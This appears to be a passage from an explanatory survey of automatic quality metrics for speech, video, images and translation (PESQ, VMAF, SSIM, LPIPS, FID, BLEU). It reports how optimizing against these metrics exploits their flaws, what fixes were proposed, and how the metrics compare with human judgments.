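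The ESTOI scores and speech recognition results showed little sign of a problem. The PESQetarian's output scored higher on ESTOI than the noisy input, and the recognizer made only slightly more errors on it. Both measures relate to whether the words are recognizable, and speech can be easy to understand but still unpleasant to hear.

### How one altered sample raised the score

The third system in the listening test was trained to maximize PESQ while distorting the waveform as much as possible, so that it would find distortions that PESQ misses. It learned to put a click at the start of each recording that was so loud that the speech after it became inaudible. The researchers had to remove the click before the test, and listeners still rated the remaining audio below the noisy mixture.

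To test whether the click alone could raise PESQ, the researchers set the first sample of each noisy recording to 666 and left the rest, including the noise, unchanged. Samples are the numbers that make up digital audio, here 16,000 per second, and they normally lie between −1 and 1. The average PESQ score rose from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have been fourth on the public leaderboard in June 2024.

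The trick works because of two details in the calculation. The first is that the level alignment measures loudness by adding up the squares of the samples. The sample of 666 adds 443,556 to this sum, while the other 64,000 samples in a four-second recording can add at most 64,000, and in normal speech add far less. The software therefore badly misjudges the recording's level, which makes it severely underestimate the disturbance.

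The click distorts the measurement of loudness, but the model of hearing removes it before the comparison, so it doesn't count as the huge disturbance it should. Before analyzing each frame, the software fades the frame in and out by multiplying its samples by a curve that starts at zero. The click is the first sample of the recording, so it is multiplied by zero.

de Oliveira and colleagues found a simple repair. They based the level on the 85th percentile of the squared samples, which one extreme value hardly affects. This made their version of PESQ essentially immune to the click, and its scores still correlated 0.973 with the original's. But the PESQetarian had not relied on a click, so the repair would not have stopped it. The ITU's guide also recommends half a second of silence at each end of a recording, a condition that the click violates.

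Another experiment showed that exploiting PESQ does not require a neural network. The researchers adjusted the samples of six noisy recordings directly, in 25,000 small steps, to raise an approximation of the PESQ score. PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, but POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73, and the recordings contained distortion and strong noise. If higher PESQ scores always meant better speech, the adjustments should have moved the recordings toward the clean speech. For some recordings, the real PESQ score eventually began to fall while the approximation kept rising, because the procedure had started to exploit differences between the two.

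### PESQ as one part of the training target

Hardly any developer would train a practical system on PESQ alone. They usually combine it with targets such as squared error, which should limit how far a system can exploit PESQ. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether this is enough.

The researchers studied two existing enhancement systems. SB-SGMSE+ came in three versions, which gave PESQ no weight, a medium weight or a high weight in training. SEMamba came in two versions, with and without a second network that predicts PESQ, as in MetricGAN. All the versions were trained on VoiceBank-DEMAND and tested on both that dataset and EARS-WHAM, a harder set of 886 recordings from a different source.

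For SB-SGMSE+, more weight on PESQ gave higher PESQ scores on both datasets. On VoiceBank-DEMAND, the average rose from 2.91 to 3.56 to 3.73. For SEMamba, including PESQ raised the score slightly on VoiceBank-DEMAND, from 3.35 to 3.42, but lowered it on EARS-WHAM, from 2.21 to 2.16. The network that predicted PESQ was trained only on VoiceBank-DEMAND and was less accurate on the unfamiliar recordings in EARS-WHAM. Its predictions were about 0.1 too low on VoiceBank-DEMAND and about 0.4 too low on EARS-WHAM.

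Twelve audio experts then listened to pairs of outputs in a soundproof booth and chose the one that sounded better overall. Each judged 56 pairs, including eight used only for practice and attention checks. The researchers took 30 recordings from each dataset and played all outputs at the same loudness.

The experts generally preferred the versions trained without PESQ. For SB-SGMSE+, the researchers summarized the choices with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each version a strength such that

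probability of preferring A to B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B).

The strengths were 0.534 without PESQ, 0.371 with medium weight and 0.095 with high weight. According to the model, a listener would choose the version without PESQ over the medium version about 59% of the time, and over the high version about 85% of the time.

For SEMamba, the experts also preferred the version without PESQ. If they had no real preference, a result at least this uneven would occur 3% of the time (p = .030). This is modest evidence, particularly because the binomial test treats every choice as independent, although each expert made many.

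The preference depended on the recordings. On VoiceBank-DEMAND, the SB-SGMSE+ versions with no PESQ weight and medium PESQ weight were close, as were the two versions of SEMamba. On EARS-WHAM, the versions without PESQ won about 15 percentage points more of the comparisons. A developer who tested only on the familiar VoiceBank-DEMAND dataset could have concluded that a moderate amount of PESQ did no harm.

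The first Hamburg experiment shows that a system can produce terrible audio and still get an excellent PESQ score if nothing else constrains it. In the second, the other targets prevented such a collapse, but listeners heard no improvement from the higher PESQ scores, and a high weight on PESQ clearly made the audio worse.

### Checking one metric with another

Researchers who know that PESQ is imperfect often report other metrics alongside it. Three common ones are CSIG, CBAK and COVL, which predict how listeners would rate the speech signal, the background noise and the overall quality. Each of these composite metrics is a weighted sum of other metrics. *Evaluation of objective measures for speech enhancement* (Hu and Loizou, 2006) introduced such composites, using listeners' ratings of speech from four older classes of noise-removal algorithms. Researchers could not learn from those ratings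 how the composites would behave on neural networks trained to raise PESQ.

All three composites include PESQ. Across the recordings and systems that de Oliveira and colleagues studied, PESQ accounted for 59.2% of the variance in CSIG, 69.0% in CBAK and 91.1% in COVL, so COVL adds little information beyond PESQ. The high weight on PESQ raised SB-SGMSE+'s PESQ score on VoiceBank-DEMAND from 2.91 to 3.73 and its COVL score from 3.53 to 4.33, although listeners liked that version least.

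A widely used evaluation script reports PESQ, the three composites, a signal-to-noise ratio and a measure of intelligibility. Four of these six numbers contain PESQ, and the signal-to-noise ratio is also a component of CBAK. If a system improves on most of them, a reader may think that several metrics have independently confirmed the improvement, even though most of the agreement comes from PESQ. A second metric adds evidence only if it is likely to be right where the first is wrong. It should therefore share no component with the first and play no part in training the system, and researchers should have compared its scores with listeners' judgments of similar outputs.

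Even a separate metric can miss a smaller fault. POLQA exposed the PESQetarian, and in the later experiment it correctly ranked the high-weight version of SB-SGMSE+ last. But on EARS-WHAM it gave the medium-weight version 3.13 and the version without PESQ 2.98, although listeners preferred the version without PESQ overall. POLQA works in a broadly similar way to PESQ, so the two may share some errors. DistillMOS, a neural network that predicts ratings without a reference, ranked all three versions in the same order as the listeners on both datasets, but a ranking of only three versions is weak evidence that it would do so for other systems.

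## Streaming video: VMAF and scores raised by preprocessing

A streaming service stores each film in many compressed versions to suit different screens and connection speeds. No human panel could rate them all, so Netflix and several universities developed Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion (VMAF), a metric that predicts how viewers would rate a compressed video. Netflix released it as free software. Many developers of video compression programs, called encoders, adopted it, and some raised their scores by sharpening the picture before compressing it. Netflix kept VMAF and revised it, whereas the ITU had replaced PESQ with a different metric. Netflix added a version for comparing encoders in 2020 and released a new generation, VMAF v1, in June 2026.

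### Features, training and screen

VMAF compares each frame of a video with the same frame of the original. The first generation, now called v0, calculates six features. Four measure visual information fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the original's information a viewer can still extract, at different levels of detail. The fifth, the detail loss metric (DLM), measures how much texture and edge detail survives, and the sixth measures motion between frames. A support vector regression, a statistical model that learns from examples, combines the six features into one score per frame, and users normally average these scores over the video.

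Netflix trained the regression on viewers' mean opinion scores (MOS), converted to a scale that ends at 100. According to Streaming Learning Center's *Best Practices for Netflix's VMAF Metric*, a rating of "bad" corresponds to about 20 and "excellent" to 100, so a VMAF score of 70 lies between "fair" and "good."

In *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations* (2020), Netflix's Zhi Li sets out the calculation of VIF. For a single patch of the picture, it amounts to

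VIF = log₂(1 + g² × S ÷ (V + N)) ÷ log₂(1 + S ÷ N).

S is the variance of the original patch, a measure of its contrast. The factor g measures how much the processing strengthened or weakened that contrast, V is the variance of any noise it added, and N is a fixed amount of noise that represents the limits of human vision. An exact copy has g = 1 and V = 0, so its VIF is 1. If S is 15 times N and compression halves the contrast without adding noise, VIF falls to log₂(4.75) ÷ log₂(16), or 0.56. Multiplying the contrast by 1.5 instead raises VIF to 1.28, higher than for a perfect copy.

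The default v0 model also assumes a 1920 × 1080 television viewed from three screen heights away, as Bampis, Li and colleagues explain in *VMAF v1* (2026). Faults are harder to see on a smaller screen or from farther away, so for phones v0 converts the television score with a fixed curve that Netflix estimated from viewers' ratings.

### Decisions and evidence

Netflix uses VMAF to compare compression formats and to decide how to encode each title. *VMAF* (Li, 2019) gives the example of an episode limited to 1,000 kilobits per second, which could look blocky in high definition or softer in standard definition. Netflix also puts optimization pressure on VMAF by using software that searches for the encoding with the highest average VMAF at a given bitrate.

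Netflix also reports the results of larger decisions in VMAF points. sysdesign-wiki's *Netflix — AV1* (2025) summarizes an announcement that the AV1 format carried about 30% of Netflix's streaming. AV1 sessions averaged 4.3 points higher than sessions in the older AVC format and 0.9 points higher than HEVC sessions. These averages do not show whether a viewer would notice a 0.9-point difference.

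Independent tests support VMAF as a predictor of ordinary compression quality. *Streaming across viewing conditions* (2026) compared metrics with viewers' judgments at different viewing distances and screen brightnesses. The researchers first processed the video to account for these conditions, which VMAF could not do itself. Two variants of VMAF were then among the top metrics, which did not differ significantly from one another, while PSNR performed very poorly.

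*Learning Flexible Generalization in Video Quality Assessment* (2026) reports a Kendall's tau of 0.50 to 0.55 between VMAF and individual viewers' votes on three phone models. Adapting the scores to the screen raised tau to 0.57–0.60. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.50 means agreement with 75% of votes, and 0.60 means 80%. The noise ceiling is low because these are single votes.

VMAF is less reliable when an encoder compresses some regions of the picture more heavily than others. On such video, a new metric from *CompressedVQA-AEV* (2026) correlated better with viewers' ratings than VMAF did, although the two were close on evenly compressed video.

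### Why Netflix made a second score

Increasing the contrast can raise DLM as well as VIF. DLM normally counts surviving detail only up to the amount in the original, but it makes an exception for contrast enhancement. If the vertical and horizontal detail at a point in the frame have grown in nearly the same proportion, the software counts all the detail, including the excess. Sharpening acts like a local increase in contrast, so it can trigger this exception.

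Some credit for sharpening is reasonable in a metric meant to predict viewers' ratings, because viewers may like a moderately sharpened picture. But Li acknowledges that VMAF tends to overestimate quality when developers sharpen too much.

Google added a VMAF tuning mode to libaom, an AV1 encoder, that processes the picture before compressing it. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues, 2021) cites the developers' finding that, with preprocessing, the encoder needed 37.91% fewer bits for the same VMAF score. Without preprocessing, tuning the compression decisions for VMAF saved only 4.69%. streamingmeme's *add and optimize tune vmaf mode* describes a newer mode for SVT-AV1, another AV1 encoder, that sharpens the picture without running VMAF during encoding.

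People comparing encoders usually want to know how well each one preserves the original at a given bitrate. A sharpening filter can be placed in front of any encoder, so the points it adds do not measure compression. The filter may also be built into the encoder, where outsiders often cannot remove it, particularly if the software is proprietary. Netflix therefore created a version of the metric called VMAF NEG, for "no enhancement gain," which caps g at 1 and limits the detail that DLM counts to the amount in the original.

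Li's example uses one frame of a standard test video, with VMAF's usual cap of 100 turned off:

| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast raised by histogram equalization | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed by libaom | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed by libaom in its VMAF mode | 104.8 | 87.7 |

VMAF ranks libaom's VMAF mode above its normal mode, and NEG reverses the order. NEG also penalizes sharpening instead of just ignoring it, scoring the uncompressed sharpened frame 12 points below the original. This makes NEG unreliable for judging whether a streaming service's customers would like a sharpened picture. Ordinary VMAF is better for that if the sharpening is moderate, but it is the wrong metric for measuring compression alone.

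On ordinary compressed video, NEG typically scores 1 to 3 points lower than VMAF. Li found that NEG correlated with viewers' ratings as well as VMAF did on two datasets. In *Learning Flexible Generalization in Video Quality Assessment*, however, NEG correlated less well with viewers' ratings than VMAF did on the three phone models, with a tau of 0.42 to 0.47 before adaptation to the screen. How much the caps weaken the correlation may therefore depend on the videos.

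### The Moscow State University study

Siniukov and colleagues tested how far preprocessing could raise both scores. They collected 618 high-definition videos, including professional footage, users' own recordings and computer animation. They applied filters that changed contrast, brightness or sharpness, and used a search algorithm to find the settings that raised VMAF most. To save time, they searched using only the first ten frames of each video.

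The most effective filter, CLAHE, increases contrast separately in each part of the picture. It raised VMAF by a median of 50.2% and a maximum of 218.8%. These gains are relative to the untouched original's score, which is close to 100, so the researchers must have turned off the usual cap of 100, which would have hidden most of the gain. But compressed video usually scores below 100, so a filter can raise its score even with the cap on. The gains remained when the researchers compressed longer clips with the x265 encoder at 2 to 10 megabits per second, and they were generally larger at high bitrates.

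For the viewer comparison, the researchers chose six videos that differed in brightness, detail and motion, and used the original and five filtered versions of each. On a crowdsourcing site, 114 participants saw pairs of versions and chose the one that looked better. The researchers discarded the votes of anyone who failed control questions with an obvious answer, which left 1,584 votes.

Viewers preferred the original in 58.3% of its direct comparisons with filtered versions, although the filters had raised VMAF by an average of 46%. The researchers take this to mean that the versions were mostly indistinguishable. But if all pairs appeared equally often, about 528 answers involved the original, and 58.3% of that many suggests a slight preference for it. Results also varied by filter. Viewers rated Drago's tone mapping above the original and a combination of brightness correction and sharpening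 worst. Because they were choosing the better-looking picture rather than the more faithful one, tone mapping's high rating does not show that it preserved the original.

The researchers then tested NEG on 22 compressed videos. Brightness correction combined with sharpening raised the NEG score by 5.93% on average and 23.6% at most, with gains above 5% on 15 videos. Netflix's caps had greatly reduced the problem but not removed it. Viewers had also liked this combination least, though its settings may have differed between the two tests.

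### VMAF v1

By 2026 Netflix had known about several of VMAF's faults for years. The update list in *VMAF*, the project's public repository, dates NEG to July 2020 and a separate detector for banding to October 2021. Banding is visible steps of color or brightness in smooth areas such as a sky. v0 also misses color errors because it uses only the brightness of the picture. Chen, Bampis and colleagues (2020) had already worked on measuring these errors in *Perceptual Video Quality Prediction Emphasizing Chroma Distortions*.

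Bampis and colleagues say v0 could lead to bad encoding decisions because, at low bitrates, it tended to score a higher resolution with distracting blocks above a lower resolution without them. They attribute this partly to DLM, which measures lost detail but is less sensitive to what compression adds, such as block edges. VMAF v1 combines DLM with a measure of added impairments that DLM's designers had proposed alongside it.

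thenote.app's *VMAF v1*, a summary of the announcement, lists the other main changes:

- **Banding:** v1 includes the banding detector as a feature.
- **Color:** a new feature measures errors in the color channels.
- **Viewing distance:** v1 adjusts the features themselves to the viewing distance, instead of converting a finished television score with a curve.
- **Enhancement:** the NEG limits are on by default, to preserve the look that the filmmakers intended.

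The last change shifts what VMAF measures by default from how much viewers would like the picture toward how well it preserves the original. Netflix calibrated v1 to the v0 scale, but the two versions still score some videos differently. A sharpened video may score much lower on v1 only because sharpening no longer raises the default score. A change in a video's score after an upgrade therefore does not necessarily mean its quality has changed.

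Bampis and colleagues describe v1 as more accurate. But its new features give it a different validated range from v0's, so earlier comparisons between v0 and human panels cannot establish how accurate v1 is. It would also be sensible to test v1 with the filters that raised NEG scores in Moscow.

Some researchers already use v1 scores in place of viewers' ratings. In one part of *JEVQA* (2026), researchers made 1,936 encodings of 22 clips and treated the encodings' v1 scores as the correct answers for a new quality model. This can show how well the new model reproduces VMAF, including VMAF's errors, but not how well it predicts viewers' ratings.

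### Metrics, experts or laboratory viewers

The experts who write international video compression standards have to accept or reject many proposed changes, each of which may improve the picture only slightly. They usually rely on PSNR during development, and laboratories test the finished standard with viewers. *Remote expert viewing, laboratory tests or objective metrics* (Wien and Jung, 2024) reports that these final tests have consistently shown substantial visual gains. The tests do not show whether each earlier decision was right.

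Wien and Jung examined 232 comparisons, mostly of tools based on neural networks, that video experts had judged during six standards meetings in 2021 and 2022. The experts watched on their own computers. Under the rules, experts were asked not to judge proposals from their own institutions, and organizers included control pairs to catch inattentive viewers. For a laboratory test with non-experts, Wien and Jung selected 52 difficult pairs. In some, metrics had conflicted with one another or with the experts' judgments, and in others the experts had seen almost no difference.

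The experts, who had to choose one version over the other, distinguished the versions better than the laboratory viewers did. Experts are therefore useful for detecting small improvements, but a difference that only they can see may not matter to a streaming service's customers.

PSNR and other long-established metrics often led to the same decision as both groups of people. Among the learned metrics, VMAF and Apple's AVQT were the most robust. PSNR had poor results in *Streaming across viewing conditions*, but the task there was different. Here, the standards experts compared two encodings of the same clip, so many of the differences in content and viewing conditions that mislead PSNR would have affected both encodings equally.

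Wien and Jung recommend using a few carefully chosen metrics and asking viewers about unclear cases. Disagreement between metrics can help identify such cases and can also expose preprocessing. In *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022) trained neural networks to alter images before compression to raise a chosen metric. When they targeted VIF, it scored the altered image higher in 76.3% of the tested pairs, but people preferred that image in only 1.3%. PSNR and SSIM, an older metric of structural similarity, best revealed such manipulation because their scores generally fell. The researchers warn that preprocessing designed to raise all the metrics at once could escape this check.

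## Compressed and generated images: metrics facing new kinds of error

The filters that raised VMAF scores exploited known weaknesses in the metric. Neural networks can mislead an image metric even when nobody is trying to, because they can invent detail. A restored photograph may show sharp, convincing fur even though few of the hairs are where they were in the original. Older software mostly lost detail or added noise, and researchers had designed and tested the standard metrics for those errors.

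### SSIM: luminance, contrast and structure

*Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004) proposed the structural similarity index (SSIM) as an improvement on PSNR. SSIM is based on the assumption that human vision mainly extracts the structure of a scene, so a picture that is slightly too bright should score higher than one that has lost its texture.

The software moves a small window across the original and the processed image. At each position it calculates the average brightness of the two patches (m₁ and m₂) and the standard deviation of their pixels (s₁ and s₂), which measures contrast. It also calculates their covariance (s₁₂), which is high when both patches get lighter and darker in the same places. The three terms are

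luminance = (2 × m₁ × m₂ + C₁) ÷ (m₁² + m₂² + C₁)

contrast = (2 × s₁ × s₂ + C₂) ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + C₂)

structure = (s₁₂ + C₂ ÷ 2) ÷ (s₁ × s₂ + C₂ ÷ 2).

C₁ and C₂ are small constants, about 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images, that keep the result stable in dark or flat areas. The SSIM of a patch is the product of the three terms. The score of an image is the average over all patch positions, and it equals 1 when the two images are identical.

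Suppose a patch has an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Brightening every pixel by 10, halving the contrast, and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 10 each produce a mean squared error of 100, so PSNR is 28.1 decibels. SSIM is 0.995 for the brightening, 0.82 for the halved contrast and 0.90 for the noise.

Wang and colleagues tested SSIM on 344 images they made by compressing 29 photographs with JPEG or its successor, JPEG2000. Between 13 and 25 people rated each image. SSIM predicted the ratings better than PSNR and two other metrics on every statistic, although nobody had fitted it to the ratings. These results validate SSIM for errors from the two compression formats tested.

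### LPIPS: distance between neural-network features

SSIM compares pixels at matching positions, so it can heavily penalize a small shift that people barely notice. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which instead compares the numbers that a neural network trained to recognize objects calculates at each of its layers. These numbers, called features, reflect edges, textures and shapes.

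The software runs both images through the network. At each position in a layer, it scales each image's list of features to length 1, subtracts one list from the other, multiplies each difference by a weight, squares the results and adds them up. It averages these sums over all positions in the layer and then adds the averages from all the layers. A lower result means the images are more alike.

The weights come from human choices. People saw a 64 × 64 pixel patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the one closer to the original. The full dataset contains 484,000 judgments. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, JPEG compression and the output of 96 small neural networks. The test set also included the output of real software that enlarges images, removes blur, adds color or creates video frames between existing ones.

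Two people choosing between the same versions would agree 73.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% by guessing. Before any fitting, features from three standard networks agreed with people's choices 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, while SSIM agreed 63.1% of the time. Fitting the weights raised agreement on the real software's output by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Training the whole network on the human choices improved agreement on the artificial distortions but lowered it on the real software's output, apparently because the network had learned the errors in its training data too specifically.

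### PIPAL: images restored by generative networks

Super-resolution software enlarges a small image and fills in the missing detail. Developers first trained neural networks for this by minimizing pixel errors, which raises PSNR. Around 2017 they began using generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a second network is trained to distinguish the output from real photographs and the first is trained to make that harder. GANs produce much sharper but partly invented texture.

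*PIPAL* (Gu, Cai and colleagues, 2020) tested metrics on 29,000 images, made by altering each of 250 patches from high-quality photographs in 116 ways. The alterations included blur, noise, compression and the output of many restoration programs, 19 of them based on GANs.

People compared pairs of versions and chose the one more similar to the original. The researchers turned 1.13 million such judgments into scores with the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. Every image started at 1,400 points, and after each comparison

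new score = old score + 16 × (result − expected result),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the probability of winning given the two current scores. An image with 1,500 points has a 36% chance against one with 1,600, so it gains about 10 points if it wins and loses about 6 if it doesn't.

The table shows how strongly several metrics correlate with these scores (Spearman rank correlation). PieAPP is another neural network fitted to human choices. NIQE uses no reference image and measures how far an image departs from the statistics of natural photographs.

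| Metric | Blur, noise, compression and similar | Super-resolution trained for PSNR | Super-resolution with GANs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| SSIM | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| LPIPS | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| PieAPP | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| NIQE | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

All five metrics did worse on GANs than on the networks trained for PSNR. Over the whole dataset the best metric, PieAPP, reached about 0.71, compared with about 0.90 on an older dataset. Gu and colleagues left out very severe distortions, so a narrower range of quality may explain some of the drop, as in the television trials.

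PSNR tended to rank whole systems in the opposite order from people. Gu and colleagues list average scores for 12 super-resolution systems published between 2013 and 2019. ESRGAN, which people rated highest, was eleventh by PSNR, and the system they rated second was last. Calculated from these averages, the rank correlation with people's ratings is −0.58 for PSNR, −0.57 for SSIM and 0.82 for LPIPS. LPIPS therefore ranked these systems fairly well, although it was unreliable on single GAN images.

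Gu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to small misalignments between images. People hardly notice when a hair or leaf in dense texture moves slightly, but most metrics count it as an error. Changing LPIPS to tolerate small shifts raised its correlation on GAN images only from 0.49 to 0.51, so misalignment is at most part of the explanation. The researchers also altered an ESRGAN image to improve its LPIPS score while holding PSNR constant, and the result had serious visible faults. LPIPS measured these systems better than SSIM did, but it would still have been risky as a training target.

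### Closeness to the original against natural appearance

A better similarity metric would not remove the whole conflict. Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that software restoring a damaged image eventually has to choose between keeping the image close to the original and making it look natural.

Suppose a damaged image doesn't show whether two neighboring pixels were black then white or white then black, and both are equally likely. Let black be 0 and white be 1. If the software paints both pixels gray, each is off by 0.5 and the mean squared error is always 0.25. If it picks one of the two patterns at random, the error is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, or 0.5 on average. The average error is lower for gray, even though the random pick looks real and an observer could spot the gray as a restoration because no original contains it.

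Blau and Michaeli call the average difference from the original "distortion." They define perceptual quality by how different the whole population of restored images is from the population of natural ones. The measure can be the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with nothing in common. An ideal observer who has to say whether an image is real or restored then succeeds with

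probability of success = ½ + ½ × total variation distance.

The theorem concerns the most natural appearance any software could achieve at a given level of distortion. Lowering the allowed distortion can leave this best appearance unchanged or make it worse, but cannot improve it. This holds for every measure of distortion, including SSIM and distances between network features, though the tradeoff may be milder for some measures than for others. When distortion is already low, reducing it further worsens the best achievable appearance the most.

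Blau and Michaeli also proved that perfectly natural appearance never requires more than twice the smallest possible squared error, a loss of at most 3 decibels in PSNR. In the PIPAL comparison, the first GAN system, SRGAN, scored 2.6 decibels lower in PSNR than the best earlier system, but people rated it higher.

The tradeoff arises only when the damage has destroyed information, and poor software can still improve in both respects. Blau and Michaeli plotted 16 super-resolution systems by distortion and by NIQE score. No system did very well on both, and among the systems that came closest, better scores on one went with worse scores on the other. They concluded that developers should always report two metrics, one that uses a reference image and one that doesn't.

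PIPAL found that NIQE's correlation with human judgments of GAN images was close to zero, which casts doubt on NIQE as the second metric. But the participants judged similarity to the original, and NIQE is meant to measure natural appearance. A human panel can be asked to judge either one, and near the limit the two questions will favor different systems. The right question depends on how the images will be used. A doctor reading a scan needs the detail to be accurate, while someone enlarging a holiday photograph may care more that it looks natural.

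Blau and Michaeli (2019) extended the argument to compressed files in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*. Making a compressed image look more natural generally requires either a larger file or a greater difference from the original.

### JPEG AI

JPEG AI is a neural-network image compression standard from the committee behind JPEG. Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2025) tested 15 metrics on it in *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression*. They compressed five photographs at ten file sizes each and added comparable images from five older formats, for a total of 300 images.

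*Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (2024) argues that ordinary rating scales are too coarse for the small differences between high-quality images. Participants therefore judged which of two compressed images differed more from the original. In most comparisons, the software made the errors easier to see by enlarging the picture, doubling the pixel differences and flickering between the original and the compressed version. A statistical model converted the answers to units of just noticeable difference for the unmagnified images. The researchers collected 96,200 answers from 459 people recruited online. Their reliability check rejected about half the batches of answers from the comparisons without magnification, but only about 8% of those with it.

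On average, most metrics gave JPEG AI images better scores than images from older formats that looked equally good to people. Correlations computed only on JPEG AI images don't reveal this bias. If a metric adds the same bonus to every JPEG AI image, their order stays the same, but comparisons with older formats unfairly favor JPEG AI. SSIM's rank correlation was about 0.90 both on all 300 images and on the 50 from JPEG AI.

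The best metric also depended on the format. Across all the images, CVVDP, a detailed model of human vision, was significantly better than every other metric, with a rank correlation of 0.96. On JPEG AI alone, its correlation fell to 0.84, while VMAF NEG's rose from 0.92 to 0.96. These results come from only five photographs, so they are weak evidence that VMAF NEG suits neural compression in general. The JPEG committee has sought better metrics, and *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) cites the committee's final call for proposals from April 2025.

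Metrics can also underrate neural compression. Streaming Learning Center's *When Metrics Mislead* describes a neural video encoder, Deep Render, that needed 45% less data than SVT-AV1 for the same quality as rated by viewers, but only 3% less as measured by VMAF. A developer therefore cannot correct for neural compression by subtracting a fixed number of points from the metric's score.

Retraining helps more. The same article summarizes a study that used 810 clips from conventional and neural video encoders to measure how well metrics ranked the encoders. The study scored the metrics with a version of Kendall's tau that treats statistically indistinguishable ratings as ties. PSNR scored 0.82, a retrained VMAF 0.90, and a new metric built for neural encoders 0.93, against a ceiling of 0.975. The new metric was trained on ratings of clips in the same dataset, so its accuracy on later encoders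 is still untested.

### Images with no original: the Fréchet Inception Distance

An image generator that invents a bedroom or a face has no original to match. Researchers usually compare a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The software runs about 50,000 images of each kind through Inception-V3, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and records 2,048 features per image. It then calculates

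FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + trace(S₁ + S₂ − 2 × (S₁S₂)^½),

where m₁ and m₂ are the lists of average features and S₁ and S₂ are the covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together. The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A lower FID is better. FID works only at the system level and combines realism with variety, because a generator that keeps producing one perfect face has too little variation.

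*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared FID and other metrics with human judgments of 41 generators. Each generator was trained on one of four kinds of image: small pictures of objects, larger photographs of many subjects, bedrooms, or faces. More than 1,000 paid participants saw one image at a time and said whether it was real or generated, giving 207,000 answers. Each generator's score was its human error rate, the share of answers that were wrong.

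No existing metric correlated strongly with the human error rate. Diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, fooled people significantly more often than any other type of model in three of the four groups, and tied with GANs on faces. Yet GANs often had the better FID, so a researcher choosing by FID could have rejected the more realistic generator.

FID also rewards variety, which people judging single images cannot see, but this doesn't explain the diffusion models' poor FID. Stein and colleagues found that these models' variety was closer to that of the real images. The researchers blame Inception-V3. On pictures of faces, the regions that most influenced its features were mostly outside the face, and on bedrooms they covered a single object.

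Replacing Inception-V3 with DINOv2, a network trained on a large, varied set of images without category labels, made the distance agree with people's judgments. Because the researchers chose DINOv2 by comparing several networks against the same human answers, the choice needs confirmation on newer generators.

The human error rate cannot reveal copying, because a generator that copied its training images would fool everyone. Human judgments of realism therefore cannot replace a direct search for copies. Stein and colleagues found copied images, especially from generators trained on small images, and no existing metric could reliably distinguish copying from other faults.

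### Model graders, attribute by attribute

Generators that follow written instructions make errors that are hard to describe as distortion. *Quality Prediction of AI Generated Images and Videos* (Ghildyal, Chen and colleagues, 2024) mentions extra limbs and impossible animals, and shows a sharp, attractive street scene with signs in a nonsensical language. SSIM and VMAF need an original to compare against and cannot check for such errors. Researchers therefore use multimodal model graders, which are language models that also accept images, video or sound.

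*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2026) compared such graders with people on six attributes: aesthetics, freedom from artifacts, anatomical accuracy, composition, presence of the requested objects, and style. People easily judged all six when the researchers varied them one at a time, but models had much more difficulty learning to judge some, including anatomical accuracy. The attributes were also much less closely related in the models' judgments than in people's, so a grader's overall score may reflect a different idea of quality from a person's.

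*Omni-Judge* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied video with sound. It used 300 prompts written by real users and generated a clip for each with OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3. Six doctoral students rated the clips from 1 to 5 on nine attributes. The automated grader scored each attribute separately, with instructions specific to that attribute.

Overall, the model's scores correlated with the human ratings about as well as traditional metrics did. The model did best on questions of meaning, such as whether the picture and sound matched the prompt, and worse than traditional metrics on video quality and on synchronization between sound and picture. Liang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the limited number of frames the model processes. Frozen frames, flickering colors and speech that doesn't match the lips may be impossible to detect in a sparse sample of frames.

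This weakness could affect a choice between the two generators. The students rated Sora 2 higher for matching the picture to the prompt (4.73 against 4.45), a criterion on which the grader did well. They rated Veo 3 higher for video quality (4.49 against 4.32) and synchronization (3.60 against 3.41), on which the grader did poorly. Someone relying on the grader alone could miss some of Veo 3's advantages. The results may also somewhat overstate how well the grader performs, because the researchers wrote its instructions after analyzing the students' ratings of these clips.

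## Machine translation: from word overlap to model graders

A sentence can have many good translations, so software that compares a translation with a professional's reference has to distinguish harmless differences in wording from errors in meaning. BLEU, the standard metric for decades, does not make this distinction. Later metrics were trained on human ratings to make it, and many of the newest are model graders that need no reference.

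### BLEU: counting shared strings of words

BLEU dates from 2002. It compares n-grams, which are strings of n consecutive words. For strings of one, two, three and four words, the software calculates the precision, meaning the share of the translation's strings that also occur in the reference. The score is then

BLEU = 100 × brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼,

where p₁ to p₄ are the four precisions. The brevity penalty is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r ÷ c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the translation.

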